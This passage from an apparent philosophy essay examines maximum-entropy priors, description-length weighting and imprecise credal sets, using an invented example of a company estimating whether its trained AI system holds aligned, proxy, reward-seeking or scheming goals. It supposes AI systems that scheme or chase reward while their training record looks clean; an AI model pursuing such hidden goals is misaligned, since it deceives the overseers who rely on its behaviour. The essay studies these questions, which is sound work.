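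If the list of possible goals is infinite, no uniform prior exists, because equal positive weights have an infinite total and cannot be scaled to add up to 1. No maximum entropy distribution exists either, because one can always raise the entropy by spreading the credence more thinly.

### Whether any symmetry holds between goals

To find the base measure, Jaynes starts by requiring that problems with the same prior information be assigned the same prior probabilities. He then looks for changes to a problem that leave that information unchanged. Suppose two observers want to know the rate λ at which some random event happens, and their clocks run at different speeds. If neither knows anything about the time scale, they have the same prior information, so their priors must have the same form even though they express the rate in different units. Only a density proportional to 1/λ satisfies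 this. It gives a rate between 1 and 10 the same weight as a rate between 10 and 100.

In a finite case such as a well-shuffled deck, swapping the names of any two cards leaves the problem unchanged, and only equal credences stay the same under every swap. Jaynes calls this indifference between problems rather than between events, and thinks it also resolves Bertrand's paradox about the random chord.

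This argument supports an even spread over the 1,000 goals only if swapping any two of them would leave the company in the same state of knowledge. Swapping "keep the software working as customers want" with "fill as much storage as possible with digits of pi" would not, because the company knows that the first is the task it trained on and that the second leads to good behaviour only by way of a plan. Swapping the digits of pi for the digits of another constant more plausibly would, because the company has no idea which of those two aims training would favour.

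Symmetry may therefore justify an even spread within a kind of goal, or at least within parts of it, while leaving open how much credence each kind gets. Jaynes explains that when there are too few transformations for the number of unknowns, the prior is only partly determined, and an arbitrary function remains in the formula. In the company's case, four numbers that add up to 1 remain undetermined, and one of them is the probability of alignment.

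Jaynes has another prior that might seem to help when the chance θ that an experiment succeeds is unknown. He imagines a population whose members have read conflicting propaganda and hold every sort of opinion about θ. He counts the population as completely ignorant if one more piece of evidence changes each person's opinion but leaves the distribution of opinions unchanged. The prior density must then be proportional to 1/[θ(1 − θ)], which is concentrated near 0 and 1. This suits a chemist with a jar of some unknown compound, who sees one sample dissolve in water and concludes that they all will. With a uniform prior over θ, the chemist would give the next sample only a 2/3 chance of dissolving.

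The density may suit training too, since Langosco and colleagues found the same misdirected behaviour in run after run. But the chemist can see whether the sample dissolves, while the company can't tell from its record whether a run produced an aligned goal. The density also treats success and failure alike, so using it for "aligned" and "misaligned" means ignoring the table of goals.

### A lower bound on the probability of alignment

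Suppose the company learns, from a source it trusts completely, that the probability of alignment is at least 0.3. If alignment has probability *a*, entropy is highest when the credence is even within the 10 aligned goals and within the 990 misaligned ones. The total is then

H(*a*) = *h*(*a*) + *a* log<sub>2</sub> 10 + (1 − *a*) log<sub>2</sub> 990,

where *h*(*a*) is the entropy of a coin with chance *a* of heads. This expression peaks at *a* = 0.01 and falls from there on, so the best permitted value is the lowest one, 0.3. Each aligned goal gets 0.03 and each misaligned goal about 0.0007. The credence in scheming drops from 0.80 to 0.57.

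| Base measure | Alignment before | Alignment after | Scheming after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weight on single goals | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Equal weight on the four kinds | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Equal weight on aligned and misaligned, then even within each | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

In the first two rows, the constraint fixes the credence in alignment, but the base measure still determines the credence in scheming. In the third row, the constraint changes nothing because the base measure already satisfies it.

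The first two rows give the same credences for "at least 0.3" and "exactly 0.3", which is odd because "at least 0.3" also allows 0.6 and 0.9. Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, shows that when the constraint is a range for an average, the method returns the uniform distribution if it falls inside the range, and otherwise treats the nearer edge as the exact value. Jon Williamson, a philosopher who has done much to develop Jaynes's approach, accepts a similar result. Williamson (2023), in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, holds that if a chance is known to be either *x* or *y*, every value between them is a permissible credence. On this view, a company that gives single goals equal weight would again settle on 0.3 if told that the chance of alignment is 0.3 or 0.9.

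Trusted bounds of this sort are also hard to find. Jaynes restricts his method to "testable information", meaning that we can clearly tell whether any proposed distribution agrees with it. For example, "There is at least a 90 per cent probability that θ is above 10" is testable, but "Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that θ might be greater than 100" is not, even if Jones is wise. Most of what people know about the goals of AI systems, such as an engineer's impression that a model is trying to help, seems closer to the remark about Jones.

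### Shorter goals and longer ones

The second constraint fixes an average. Suppose each goal has a description in some language, *L*<sub>i</sub> bits long, and the company knows the expected length of the goal that training will instil. Jaynes gives the general solution for constraints of this type, and here it is

*p*<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>−λ*L*<sub>i</sub></sup> / Z,

where Z makes the credences add up to 1 and the expected length determines λ. If the expected length is below the plain average over the list, λ is positive and the weights fall exponentially with length. When λ is the natural logarithm of 2, each extra bit halves the weight, and a goal of length *L* gets 2<sup>−*L*</sup>. That case has a motivation of its own, because 2<sup>−*L*</sup> is the chance that a run of coin flips spells out one particular description of *L* bits. It also works on an endless list. As long as no description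 is the beginning of another, the weights have a finite total.

Let each aligned goal take 12 bits, each proxy 10, each reward goal 8 and each unrelated aim 14. These lengths are invented, like the rest of the example. In units of 2<sup>−14</sup>, each aligned goal has a weight of 4, so the ten aligned goals together have a weight of 40.

| Kind of goal | Number | Length in bits | Total weight | Credence | Credence if aligned goals take 6 bits |
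| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aligned | 10 | 12 | 40 | 0.005 | 0.23 |
| Proxy | 90 | 10 | 1,440 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Reward or approval | 100 | 8 | 6,400 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Unrelated long-term aim | 800 | 14 | 800 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The probability of alignment is 40/8,680, or about 0.005, half its value under the even spread. The probability of scheming falls from 0.80 to 0.09, and reward seeking becomes the most likely possibility.

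In the last column, the company starts from a model pretrained on a lot of human text. Such a model may already have something like a concept of what customers want, and a goal that can refer to an existing concept needs a shorter description. If this brings the aligned goals down to 6 bits, their total weight is 2,560 out of 11,200, and the credence in alignment is about 0.23. But pretraining might also shorten the descriptions of other goals, including the reward goals, because human text is full of people seeking approval. If the reward goals gained the same six-bit advantage over the other two kinds, the credence in alignment would fall back to about 0.006.

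The factor of 2 per bit is a choice, and it corresponds to an expected length of about 8.9 bits. If the company had known that the expected length was 11 bits, the method would have given alignment a probability of 0.01 and scheming 0.43. At 13.02 bits, it returns the even spread. Nobody has measured the expected length of the goals that training instils, so in practice people choose the rate of decline first, then derive from it the expected length that is supposed to be the constraint.

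Weighting by length changes the effect of the count more than the table suggests. There are only 2<sup>*L*</sup> strings of *L* bits, so a class with many members needs longer descriptions to tell them apart. Suppose it takes *k* bits to describe a class of *N* goals and a further log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits to pick out one member. Each member then has a weight of 2<sup>−*k*</sup>/*N*, and the whole class has a weight of 2<sup>−*k*</sup>, whatever *N* is. The lengths in the table imply that the four kinds take about 8.7, 3.5, 1.4 and 4.4 bits to describe, in the order of the rows. With this weighting, the 800 unrelated aims get no extra weight from their number. Hubinger's claim that a count over programs still favours schemers therefore has to depend on "some long-term aim or other" being short to describe.

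How short depends on the language. The shortest program that outputs a given thing may take few bits in one programming language and many in another. A result called the invariance theorem limits the difference. For any two general-purpose languages A and B there is a constant *c* such that, for every *x*,

|K<sub>A</sub>(*x*) − K<sub>B</sub>(*x*)| ≤ *c*,

where K is the length of the shortest program for *x*. The reason is simple: a program in A can begin with an interpreter for B, and the interpreter has a fixed length.

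This is reassuring for someone predicting a long stream of data, because a disagreement of *c* bits changes the weights by a factor of at most 2<sup>*c*</sup>, which enough data will overwhelm. But more of the same training record cannot shift the company's credences. The constant is not small, either. Six bits raised the credence in alignment from 0.005 to 0.23, eight would raise it to 0.54, and an interpreter is normally far longer than eight bits. It is fair to penalize a language contrived to make aligned goals short for its own complexity, but measuring that complexity requires another language, and choosing that one raises the same problem.

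The relevant language is presumably the network's own, so what matters is how easily SGD can build a given goal from what the network already represents. That depends on how training works, so experiments could provide evidence about it, but it can't be derived by reasoning about entropy.

### Entropy as an argument for doom

Adele Lopez's draft *AGI: The Depth of Our Uncertainty* aims to show that ignorance about artificial general intelligence implies near-certain doom, given the current balance of effort between capabilities and alignment. Lopez posted it unfinished, and the argument stops well before its conclusion. The section on orthogonality, the idea that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, has a heading but no text.

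The part that exists is mostly about physics. Lopez writes that entropy is the uncertainty left in an observer's model, and that it limits how much work the observer can get out of a system. Someone who knows that the molecules in a hot object mostly vibrate along one axis can build a better engine than someone who knows only its temperature. Lopez then describes an optimiser as a modeller that reduces uncertainty, an engine that turns the knowledge into work, and an actuator that directs the work towards certain arrangements of matter.

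This might become an argument that people cannot steer a system they do not understand. Concluding that doom would follow also requires assuming that nearly everything an unsteered system might do would be disastrous, and "nearly everything" has meaning only relative to a base measure. In the running example, misalignment is at least 99 per cent probable with equal weight on single goals or with the first set of description lengths, but only 75 to 77 per cent probable with equal weight on the four kinds or with the shorter aligned goals. Near-certainty therefore requires a measure that gives the aligned goals at most about a hundredth of the weight. A measure over physical arrangements of matter would easily meet this requirement, since hardly any arrangements contain living people, but a trained system does not choose among them at random.

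The base measure physicists use is volume in the space of positions and momenta. Josiah Willard Gibbs used it, and his method had enormous practical success once physicists had adapted it to quantum theory. Nothing comparable supports any measure over goals. Lopez also insists that entropy depends on what the observer knows, which weakens the intended conclusion that doom is near-certain. An observer who knew more about training would have a different entropy, so doom would be near-certain only relative to the first observer's ignorance.

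### Ignorance that turns into certainty

Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony published the best-known technical objection in 1971, and it applies even when everyone accepts the base measure. In a system with seven energy states, numbered 1 to 7, maximum entropy gives each state a credence of 1/7, about 0.143, when there is no further information. If one then learns that the expected energy is 4, the credences do not change. If it is 3, they tilt towards the low states and the credence in state 4 drops to about 0.125. If it is 5, they tilt towards the high states and the credence in state 4 again drops to about 0.125. Every expected energy except 4 lowers the credence in state 4, and none raises it.

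A person who knows that new information can only lower a credence should already have a lower one. Friedman argues that the only way to avoid this problem is to be certain in advance that the expected energy will turn out to be 4, but it would be strange for someone who claims ignorance to be certain of that.

The same thing can happen with the goals. Suppose the company has credences of 0.09 in proxy goals and 0.10 in reward goals, and is about to learn only the ratio between their probabilities. If proxy goals turn out to be nine times as probable as reward goals, the distribution closest to the old one raises the credence in scheming from 0.80 to about 0.855. If reward goals turn out to be nine times as probable, the credence in scheming rises to about 0.845. Any change in the ratio raises it, although the news is not about scheming. This is because changing the ratio adds to the divergence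 in proportion to the two goals' total credence, so minimising the divergence lowers that total.

Tribus and Motroni, in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, replied that there is no inconsistency. They argued that knowing the expected value is the midpoint leads to the same distribution as having no reason to prefer any value because the two are equivalent. Friedman answered that this begs the question. Knowing the expected value is positive information, so only someone who already accepts maximum entropy would treat it as equivalent to having no information. Friedman's argument seems stronger.

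The objection relies on a conflict between maximum entropy and conditionalisation, the practice of updating by Bayes' rule. In *Objective bayesianism, bayesian conditionalisation and voluntarism*, Williamson argues that this conflict counts against conditionalisation. That defence creates a problem here, because the conclusion that the training record cannot separate the goals depends on Bayes' rule. A more modest option, which Jaynes uses in an example about impurities in a crystal, is to maximise entropy once to get a prior and apply Bayes' rule from then on. The result may then depend on which facts one treats as constraints and which as later evidence.

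Shimony (1973), in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities*, took the objection further with a die. Arthur Hobson had defended Jaynes by proving that, under certain conditions, someone who knows only that a die is a cube with the usual spots must be certain that its long-run average is 3.5. Shimony points out that if the die's centre of mass is noticeably off the middle, some faces come up more often and the average is usually different. The person must therefore give probability zero to the centre of mass being in a large part of the die's interior, and so goes from not knowing whether the die is loaded to being sure that it is fair.

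A company could make this mistake with training runs. Suppose it plans 100 runs of the same process and gives equal credence to every possible sequence of 100 goals. As with the ravens, it could then learn nothing from earlier cases. If a perfect test showed that the first 99 systems were all aligned, the company's credence that the hundredth was aligned would still be 0.01. The company began without knowing which goals training favours, but its prior makes it practically certain that training favours none.

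Jaynes offers a partial method for detecting constraints that a maximum entropy prior leaves out. The distribution with the highest entropy gives the frequencies that can arise in the most ways, and he expects to observe them only if the analysis includes every constraint at work in the experiment. If the prediction keeps failing, we should infer that a constraint is missing. For example, maximum entropy reasoning in classical physics got the heat capacities of real substances wrong because it left out the constraint that energy comes in discrete levels. Jaynes concludes that the principle is most useful when it fails. Similarly, trained networks do not overfit as a naive count predicts, which is a clue about SGD. But this inference has to come from outside the distribution, because if the prior gives a hidden bias probability zero, Bayes' rule keeps it at zero however many runs the company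 observes.

### Language as evidence

Williamson gives the most developed answer to the problem of the base measure. In *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?* he argues that rational credences should obey the laws of probability, fit the evidence, and otherwise be as even as possible between the basic possibilities. If an experiment has four outcomes and the first has a known chance of 0.1, each of the others should get 0.3. The basic possibilities are those that one's language can express, so credences depend on the language. Williamson finds this fairly harmless, because languages evolve to represent the world efficiently and so carry implicit evidence about it.

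In many subjects, it is reasonable to treat the language used to divide up the possibilities as evidence. Chemists divide matter into elements for good reasons, and someone who spread credence over elements instead of colours would be drawing on what chemists had found out. With AI goals, it is less clear what the language is evidence of. English has short expressions for wanting to help or wanting approval because people have needed to talk about other people. Those expressions may be weak evidence about a network trained from scratch on video games, and stronger evidence about a model trained on human text, whose internal concepts plausibly have something to do with the ones in the text. Even so, the 1,000-goal list is not part of English, since someone drew it up to make an argument, and the words "aligned" and "misaligned" are too recent for anybody's experience of advanced AI to have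 shaped them.

Williamson also argues for preferring even credences in the first place, because they prevent avoidable losses. The argument uses a default loss function, which represents what one might reasonably expect to lose when one knows nothing about the decision ahead. That default is a poor fit for the company, which knows that trusting a misaligned system could harm it far more than needlessly distrusting an aligned one.

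Joseph Halpern and Daphne Koller showed in 1995 that no rule can pick out a single distribution without depending on the language if it meets two mild conditions: it must respect the evidence, and it must ignore information that is irrelevant to the question. The only rule that meets both conditions and gives the same answer in every language is to keep every probability function compatible with the evidence.

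## Whether deep ignorance calls for one prior or a set

Someone who keeps every probability function that fits the evidence holds a credal set instead of a single prior. Philosophers and statisticians defended sets long before people worried about AI goals, mainly because they thought sparse or unclear evidence does not support an exact number. Some claim only that a rational person may have imprecise credences. Others think that poor evidence can make a precise credence irrational. Carr (2019) argues against this stronger view in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*. The dispute is about what the evidence supports rather than human limitations, and Carr allows that people may be unable to tell a credence of 0.8 from one of 0.8000000000000001.

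*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) gives a standard example. A stranger on the street takes a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a smaller tube of toothpaste. If a passer-by had to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, credences of 0.18, 0.54 and 0.91 would all seem baseless, and thinking faster would not help. Elga contrasts this with two easier cases. A coin that landed heads in 83% of thousands of tosses warrants a credence of about 0.83 in heads. The claim that an even number of people were born in 1984 warrants about 0.5, although hardly anyone has evidence about it. The second case shows that scarce evidence alone does not cause the difficulty. With the bag, the passer-by has neither a track record nor an obvious symmetry to rely on.

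Defenders of sets have adopted Elga's example, but he rejects sets because of how they would let people respond to two bets offered in sequence. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) reply that his argument assumes too much.

### How much evidence there is, and which way it leans

The economist John Maynard Keynes observed in 1921 that new evidence can raise or lower a probability but gives it a more substantial basis either way. The philosopher James Joyce based an argument for sets on this difference between the balance of evidence (which way it leans) and its weight (how much of it there is). A credal set distinguishes a well-tested coin from an untossed one, while a single credence of 0.5 in heads represents both the same way.

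Precise Bayesians reply that the difference appears in how a credence changes with new evidence. Suppose someone spreads their credence evenly over the possible biases of the untossed coin and then sees three heads in a row. Their credence in heads on the next toss rises from 0.5 to 0.8, whereas it would have stayed at 0.5 if they had been certain that the coin was fair. Carr uses this stability, called resilience, to argue that a precise credence need not express a definite view about chance. Someone whose credence is 0.5 for lack of information can also be confident that the true chance of heads is not 0.5.

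A credence's resilience is a good sign of the weight of evidence behind it only if the prior allows learning. When the company spread its credence evenly over all sequences of 100 goals, no earlier results could change its credence that the next system would be aligned. That credence is maximally resilient, but no evidence supports it. A precise Bayesian can choose a better prior, such as one that is uniform over the *proportion* of aligned systems, but then needs a reason for that choice.

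Sets do not capture the weight of evidence perfectly either. The statistician Peter Walley tentatively suggested measuring the lack of evidence by the gap between the lower and upper probabilities. But if two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, the gap may be wide even though there is more evidence than there would be with no witnesses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that nobody has yet adequately shown whether sets handle weight better than single probability functions do.

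The same entry also describes preferences that resilience cannot explain. In Daniel Ellsberg's puzzle, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If *r*, *b* and *y* are their credences in the three colours, the first preference requires *r* > *b*, and the second requires *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, and so *b* > *r*. No single credence function meets both requirements, however resilient its values are. A set of credence functions that gives red 1/3 and blue anything from 0 to 2/3 can produce both preferences, given a suitably cautious rule for choosing.

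These preferences support using a set of priors only if the preferences are rational, which a precise Bayesian can deny. People may also be applying a habit from ordinary life, where anyone who offers a bet probably knows something about the outcome. Some experiments find these preferences less often than their fame suggests.

### Whether a middling credence suspends judgement

Walley held that when there is little or no information, clever reasoning cannot reveal a most probable hypothesis. Someone in that position should be able to suspend judgement, which on one view includes declining to bet at any odds. A single probability function doesn't allow this, because if one side of a bet has an expected value of *e*, the other has −*e*, so at least one side is always acceptable. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if a company's AI system is aligned. If the company's credence in alignment is 0.25, it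 should buy the ticket for $24 and sell it for $26. If its credal set instead ran from 0.01 to 0.5, it would buy below $1 and sell above $50, and it could decline every offer in between.

Carr thinks that a credence well away from 0 and 1 is already suspended judgement, and that defenders of sets of credences want people to suspend it a second time. In her view, an exact credence, like an exact blood pressure, is a fact about the person who has it, and its exactness adds no information about what the person is uncertain of, such as how a coin will land.

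Joyce argues against this kind of reply by working out what an exact credence implies. If someone spreads their credence evenly over the possible biases of a coin, every number of heads in 100 tosses, from 0 to 100, is equally probable. The probability of fewer than 17 heads is then 17/101, which is 1/606 more than the probability of rolling a one with a fair die. Joyce asks whether anyone knows enough about the coin to call it a plain mistake to prefer betting $100 on the die. The same arithmetic applies to a company that spreads its credence evenly over the share of its training runs that would yield aligned systems. It would have to be very slightly more confident that fewer than 17 of the next 100 systems will be aligned than that the die will land on one.

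Carr agrees that nobody knows enough to call betting on the die a mistake. But she says that a person can have a credence of 17/101 while doubting that it is the rational one, and so doubt that betting on the die would be a mistake. This answers the charge that precise credences claim too much knowledge. It helps less with the bet itself, because on what Carr calls the most conservative view, people should act on their credence in the outcome, not on their doubts about that credence. The company would still have to prefer the bet on its systems because of a 1/606 difference in probability.

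### A quantity and its inverse

Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, turns the old paradoxes about indifference into an argument about suspended judgement. He starts from three plausible claims:

1. If a person is agnostic about a quantity X, and Y stands in a symmetrical relation to X, as 1/X does, the person is agnostic about Y too.
2. A person who is agnostic about X is not more confident that X lies in one interval than that it lies in another of the same length.
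3. A rational person could be agnostic about some continuous quantity.

Suppose the company knows that training favours reward goals over proxy goals by some factor X between 1 and 2, but has no idea what the factor is. If it has a single prior, the second claim requires that prior to be even over X. The company could equally have used Y = 1/X, the factor by which training favours proxy goals over reward goals, which lies between 0.5 and 1. Y is below 0.75 whenever X is above 4/3, which has a probability of 2/3 under an even prior over X. So the company is twice as confident that Y is in the lower half of its range as in the upper half. The second claim then implies that the company is not agnostic about Y, although the first claim requires it to be. No single prior satisfies all three claims. Some sciences face the choice between X and 1/X in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy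 mentions climate models, which can describe the same process by how long ice stays in a cloud or by how fast it falls.

The set of all probability densities over X does satisfy the three claims. Chandler uses the common convention that a person is more confident of A than of B only if every function in the set gives A a higher probability. For any two separate intervals, some function in the set gives the first a higher probability and another gives the second a higher probability, so the person is not more confident of either. Replacing X with Y = 1/X turns the set of all densities over X into the set of all densities over Y, so someone who is agnostic about X is also agnostic about Y.

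A precise Bayesian can respond by rejecting the second claim. The prior with a density proportional to 1/X, which Harold Jeffreys introduced and Jaynes later defended, keeps the same form when one replaces X with its inverse. Here it gives the lower half of the range a probability of about 0.585 whether one uses X or Y. This treats the two descriptions alike, but anyone who accepts it has to say that a person with no idea where X lies can still be somewhat more confident in the lower half. Using a set is awkward too, because a company that holds every density is not more confident that X lies between 1 and 1.99 than that it lies between 1.99 and 2. Chandler's argument therefore shows that a single even prior cannot represent complete agnosticism, but it leaves open whether anyone should be completely agnostic about an AI system.

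### Small improvements

Another argument for sets applies even without complete ignorance. If someone thinks two options are equally good, adding a dollar to either should settle the choice, but someone who cannot compare them may remain undecided. Beliefs can behave the same way. Anthony DiGiovanni, who has written several defences of imprecise credences, gives the example of whether pausing AI development would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe. Nearly 34,000 people signed an open letter in favour of a pause. Someone who has no idea whether a pause would help might count the signatures as slight evidence that it would. If 40,000 people had signed, the evidence would be slightly stronger, but that person would probably still have no idea.

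Suppose the new signatures are 1.05 times as probable if a pause would help as if it would not. A credence of exactly 0.5 rises to 0.512, and the person should now think that a pause is more likely to help than not. If the person's credences instead run from 0.45 to 0.65, they move to a range from about 0.462 to 0.661. That range still includes 0.5, so the person is still undecided. To raise the whole range to 0.5 or above, the evidence would have to be about 1.22 times as probable if a pause would help as if it would not. To lower the whole range to 0.5 or below, it would have to be about 1.86 times as probable if a pause would not help as if it would. The set can therefore represent someone who is undecided but easier to persuade of one answer than the other.

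The intuition is common but not decisive because, as Carr notes, people may be unable to tell what their own credences are. Someone who had a precise credence of 0.48 or 0.53 but couldn't identify it would also feel undecided before and after a small piece of news. The argument supports sets only if the person would remain undecided even with perfect introspection.

### A prior about the year 3024

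The most basic reply to all these arguments is that they rest on a misunderstanding of priors. In a 2024 forum thread, *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities*, DiGiovanni defended sets against several critics. One commenter objected to the idea that people often lack the evidence to warrant precise probabilities. For a Bayesian, the commenter wrote, probabilities represent a person's uncertainty even when there is no evidence, which is exactly what a prior is. The commenter cited a widget problem in which Jaynes supplies the averages of a few variables, but too little data to work out how they vary together, and then asks for decisions. Jaynes looks for the prior that accurately represents what the decision-maker knows, rather than complaining that the evidence doesn't warrant a probability.

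DiGiovanni answered that he has the same aim, but that no single prior seems to achieve it. The commenter called this an extremely strong claim that should be provable from facts about what the person knows. Not knowing a coin's bias doesn't prove it, because a single prior over the possible biases can represent that ignorance. DiGiovanni then asked for the commenter's prior that, in 1,000 years, a superintelligence originating on Earth will have values close to those of humans alive today. He also asked why that prior would be the only one that accurately represents what the commenter knows.

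The commenter did not give a number and replied that the two of them disagreed about the burden of proof. According to the commenter, DiGiovanni thought it unlikely from the outset that one distribution could capture a realistic state of knowledge, while the commenter did not. DiGiovanni denied holding this view and repeated the question. Another participant pointed out that someone might fail to name a prior because no prior uniquely represents their knowledge, because they do not use the one that does, or because they can only approximate it. The commenter's failure to give a number for the year 3024 therefore does not refute precise priors. The widget problem does not establish them for this question either, because maximum entropy needs a base measure, and nobody has proposed an obvious one for the values of a future superintelligence.

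The commenter also appealed to two theorems. Cox's theorem derives the laws of probability from a few conditions on degrees of plausibility. One condition is that a single real number measures each claim's plausibility, which defenders of sets deny. More generally, if a person can say of any two claims which is more likely, or that they are equally likely, and these comparisons meet certain other conditions, a single probability function represents them. If we drop the requirement that every pair be comparable and add a condition on coherence, a set of functions represents the comparisons instead.

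The other theorem concerns Dutch books, which are collections of bets that guarantee a loss. Suppose the company has a credence of 0.4 that its system is aligned and 0.4 that it is misaligned. It would sell two tickets for 40 cents each, one that pays a dollar if the system is aligned and one that pays a dollar if it is not. It would collect 80 cents and be certain to pay out a dollar. A person with a credal set avoids this, because each function in the set obeys the laws of probability and the person can refuse a bet on which the functions disagree. The argument rules out credal sets only if people must name a single price at which they would both buy and sell a bet.

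A participant in the same thread cited complete class theorems, a broader family of results. Roughly, they imply that any policy that no other policy beats in every situation will look like maximising expected utility under *some* probability function. The participant thought these results pointed strongly towards ordinary Bayesianism and that nothing comparable pointed towards sets. DiGiovanni replied that the theorems do not determine which function to use. A company could satisfy them with a prior that gives alignment a probability of 0.01 or with one that gives it 0.5. The theorems constrain how people act, and showing that the function that fits their actions also represents their beliefs requires another argument.

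### What a single number adds

In 2025 DiGiovanni gave a fuller account of why a set can be better. People form credences by applying principles they endorse, such as fitting the evidence, preferring simpler hypotheses and deferring to those who know more. These principles are vague, so writing down an exact model requires some arbitrary choices, such as whether a range should start at 0.45 or 0.42. Choosing a single number adds a second kind of arbitrariness, because it requires weighing the considerations against each other more finely than the principles specify. Using a set avoids this second kind, though the first remains.

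In the running example, the company may have good reasons to ignore the contrived partition that gave alignment a credence of 0.91, but it has much less reason to choose among 0.01, 0.25 and 0.5. If it picks 0.25, it has to claim either that the four kinds are the right cases to count or that its hunch in favour of them deserves some weight.

A set can also come from precise credences when someone does not know how two things are related. Suppose the company assigns a 0.25 chance of being aligned to each of two systems from the same training process. If it knows nothing about how their goals are connected, the probability that both are aligned could be anything from 0 to 0.25. Treating them as independent gives about 0.06, and assuming that they always turn out alike gives 0.25. Maximizing entropy gives independence, but that assumption also prevented the company from learning anything from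 99 earlier runs.

A critic may say that a person's best guess is still better than nothing. DiGiovanni accepts that people can name a number when forced to, but denies that the number must therefore be their belief. A hunch about an unfamiliar subject may be systematically wrong, and it may be unclear whether that risk outweighs any insight the hunch contains. The critic can reply that skilled forecasters in tournaments give precise probabilities for geopolitical events and do clearly better than chance. If they had reported only very wide ranges, they would have withheld useful information.

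That is the best empirical argument for precision, but it is hard to apply to AI goals. Philip Tetlock, who ran much of the research, found that the accuracy of experts' predictions fell towards chance about five years out. The lack of feedback is a bigger problem for the company than the time span. Forecasters can find out which predictions came true, but the company's training record looks the same whichever goal the system has.

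### Where the set should end

The most damaging reply to DiGiovanni is that the boundaries of a set are arbitrary too. Carr asks how murky evidence about the stranger's bag could support the interval from 0.2 to 0.8 rather than one from 0.2 to 0.80001 if it cannot support a credence of 0.44. She considers three possible answers.

- Defenders could allow several intervals. But then a precise Bayesian may equally allow several precise credences, and sets have lost their advantage. Elga's own view, that rational credences are always precise, is compatible with there being more than one permissible number.
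- Defenders could insist on the full interval from 0 to 1 unless the chances are known. But chances are almost never known, so nearly every uncertain belief would be maximally imprecise.
- Defenders could say that the edges are vague, and give some functions in the set more weight than others.

The third is the most natural. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, a forum essay replying to Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni, similarly suggests that if the range of plausible probabilities is vague, there is probably no sharp cutoff between the plausible ones and the rest. Carr argues that weights of this kind are most obviously interpreted as the person's credence that each function is the rational one to have. The set is then unnecessary, because a person can take the weighted average to get one number and represent the murkiness of the evidence as uncertainty about what it is rational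 to believe.

Choosing the weights brings back the earlier difficulty. If the company gives equal weight to the priors behind 0.01, 0.25 and 0.5, its average credence in alignment is about 0.25. If it also includes the two contrived partitions, which gave 0.91 and 0.001, the average is about 0.33. Starting from ranges does not help either. Suppose an engineer thinks alignment requires the system to have a concept of what customers want and training to have attached the system's goal to that concept. The engineer gives the first condition, and the second given the first, a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. The product of the two probabilities lies between 0.04 and 0.64, with a midpoint of 0.34. But multiplying the midpoints of the two original ranges gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25.

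Elga has a related objection to people who hold a set but bet according to its midpoint. If the passer-by's credence in toothpaste runs from 0.1 to 0.8, this rule values a ticket that pays $100 if the object is toothpaste at exactly $45. It would be strange if evidence too weak to determine a probability could determine an exact price. Averaging the functions in a set has the same odd result, unless there is a basis for the weights.

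Carr doesn't recommend a particular credence in cases where rationality requires doubt about which credence is right, because she says her view would undermine itself if it did. She also denies that unsettled norms call for unsettled beliefs. Suppose someone promises a lecturer £100 for wearing neon yellow trousers, and the lecturer turns up in a borderline shade. It may be indeterminate whether the money is due, but nobody would conclude that the person has to pay in some indeterminate way. The analogy is imperfect, since a person can decline to rank two hypotheses but there is no indeterminate way to pay £100.

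Carr's argument succeeds against the claim that murky evidence makes every precise credence irrational. Walley more or less conceded that a set meant as a complete description of someone's beliefs requires distinctions as fine as a single prior does. DiGiovanni's more modest claim survives, because some arbitrariness in setting the set's boundaries does not justify adding more by picking one prior within them. Sets also have other drawbacks. Vallinder (2018) argues in *Bayesian Variations* that imprecise credences which match the evidence in this way can fail to change no matter how much new evidence arrives.

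### Evidence that favours a number or a set

A single probability is appropriate when the evidence would lead different people to the same value regardless of their incidental choices. This evidence can be a long record of similar cases, as with the coin that landed heads 83% of the time, or a symmetry, where swapping the possibilities changes nothing a person knows. A single probability is also reasonable if several defensible methods give nearly the same result. A set of probabilities is appropriate when those methods give very different results and there is no reason to prefer one, or when someone has probabilities for the parts of a question but does not know how the parts are related.

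One way to test a particular credence is to write down the reasons for it, then change something those reasons don't mention, such as by regrouping the possibilities, replacing a quantity with its inverse, or shifting the weight between two arguments that seem about equally good. If the credence hardly moves, it is reasonable to use the single number. If it moves a lot, the range over which it moves represents the evidence better than any point within it. Imagining a small new piece of evidence also helps. Someone who assigned 0.5 but would still be undecided after learning it probably does not regard the two sides as equally likely.

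| Question for the company | Relevant evidence | Better representation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will a routine software test fail, if it failed in 170 of 1,000 similar runs? | A long record | A number near 0.17 |
| If the system wants to compute digits of pi or of another constant, which is it? | Swapping the two changes nothing the company knows | 0.5 for each |
| Which of the four kinds of goal did training instil? | The record fits all four, and reasonable partitions disagree | A set |
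| Are two systems both aligned, if each has a 0.25 chance? | Nothing about how their goals are related | A set from 0 to 0.25 |

Someone who agrees with Carr could keep a precise credence in the last two rows and treat the same evidence as a reason to doubt that credence. They would still have to choose the number, and could not claim that the evidence determined it.

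## What the count of misaligned goals implies under a set of credences

The company has good reason to use a set of credences about which goal its training instilled, but it still has to decide which probability functions belong in the set. There are at least four natural ways to decide, and they give quite different ranges for the probability of alignment, partly because they make different use of the fact that only 10 of the 1,000 goals are aligned.

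### Every prior, or only three

The most permissive choice is the vacuous set, which contains every probability function over the 1,000 goals. One function in it puts all its probability on keeping the software working, and another puts all of it on the digits of pi. The probabilities of alignment and scheming therefore both range from 0 to 1. The count doesn't affect these ranges, which would be the same if 999 goals were aligned and only one was not.

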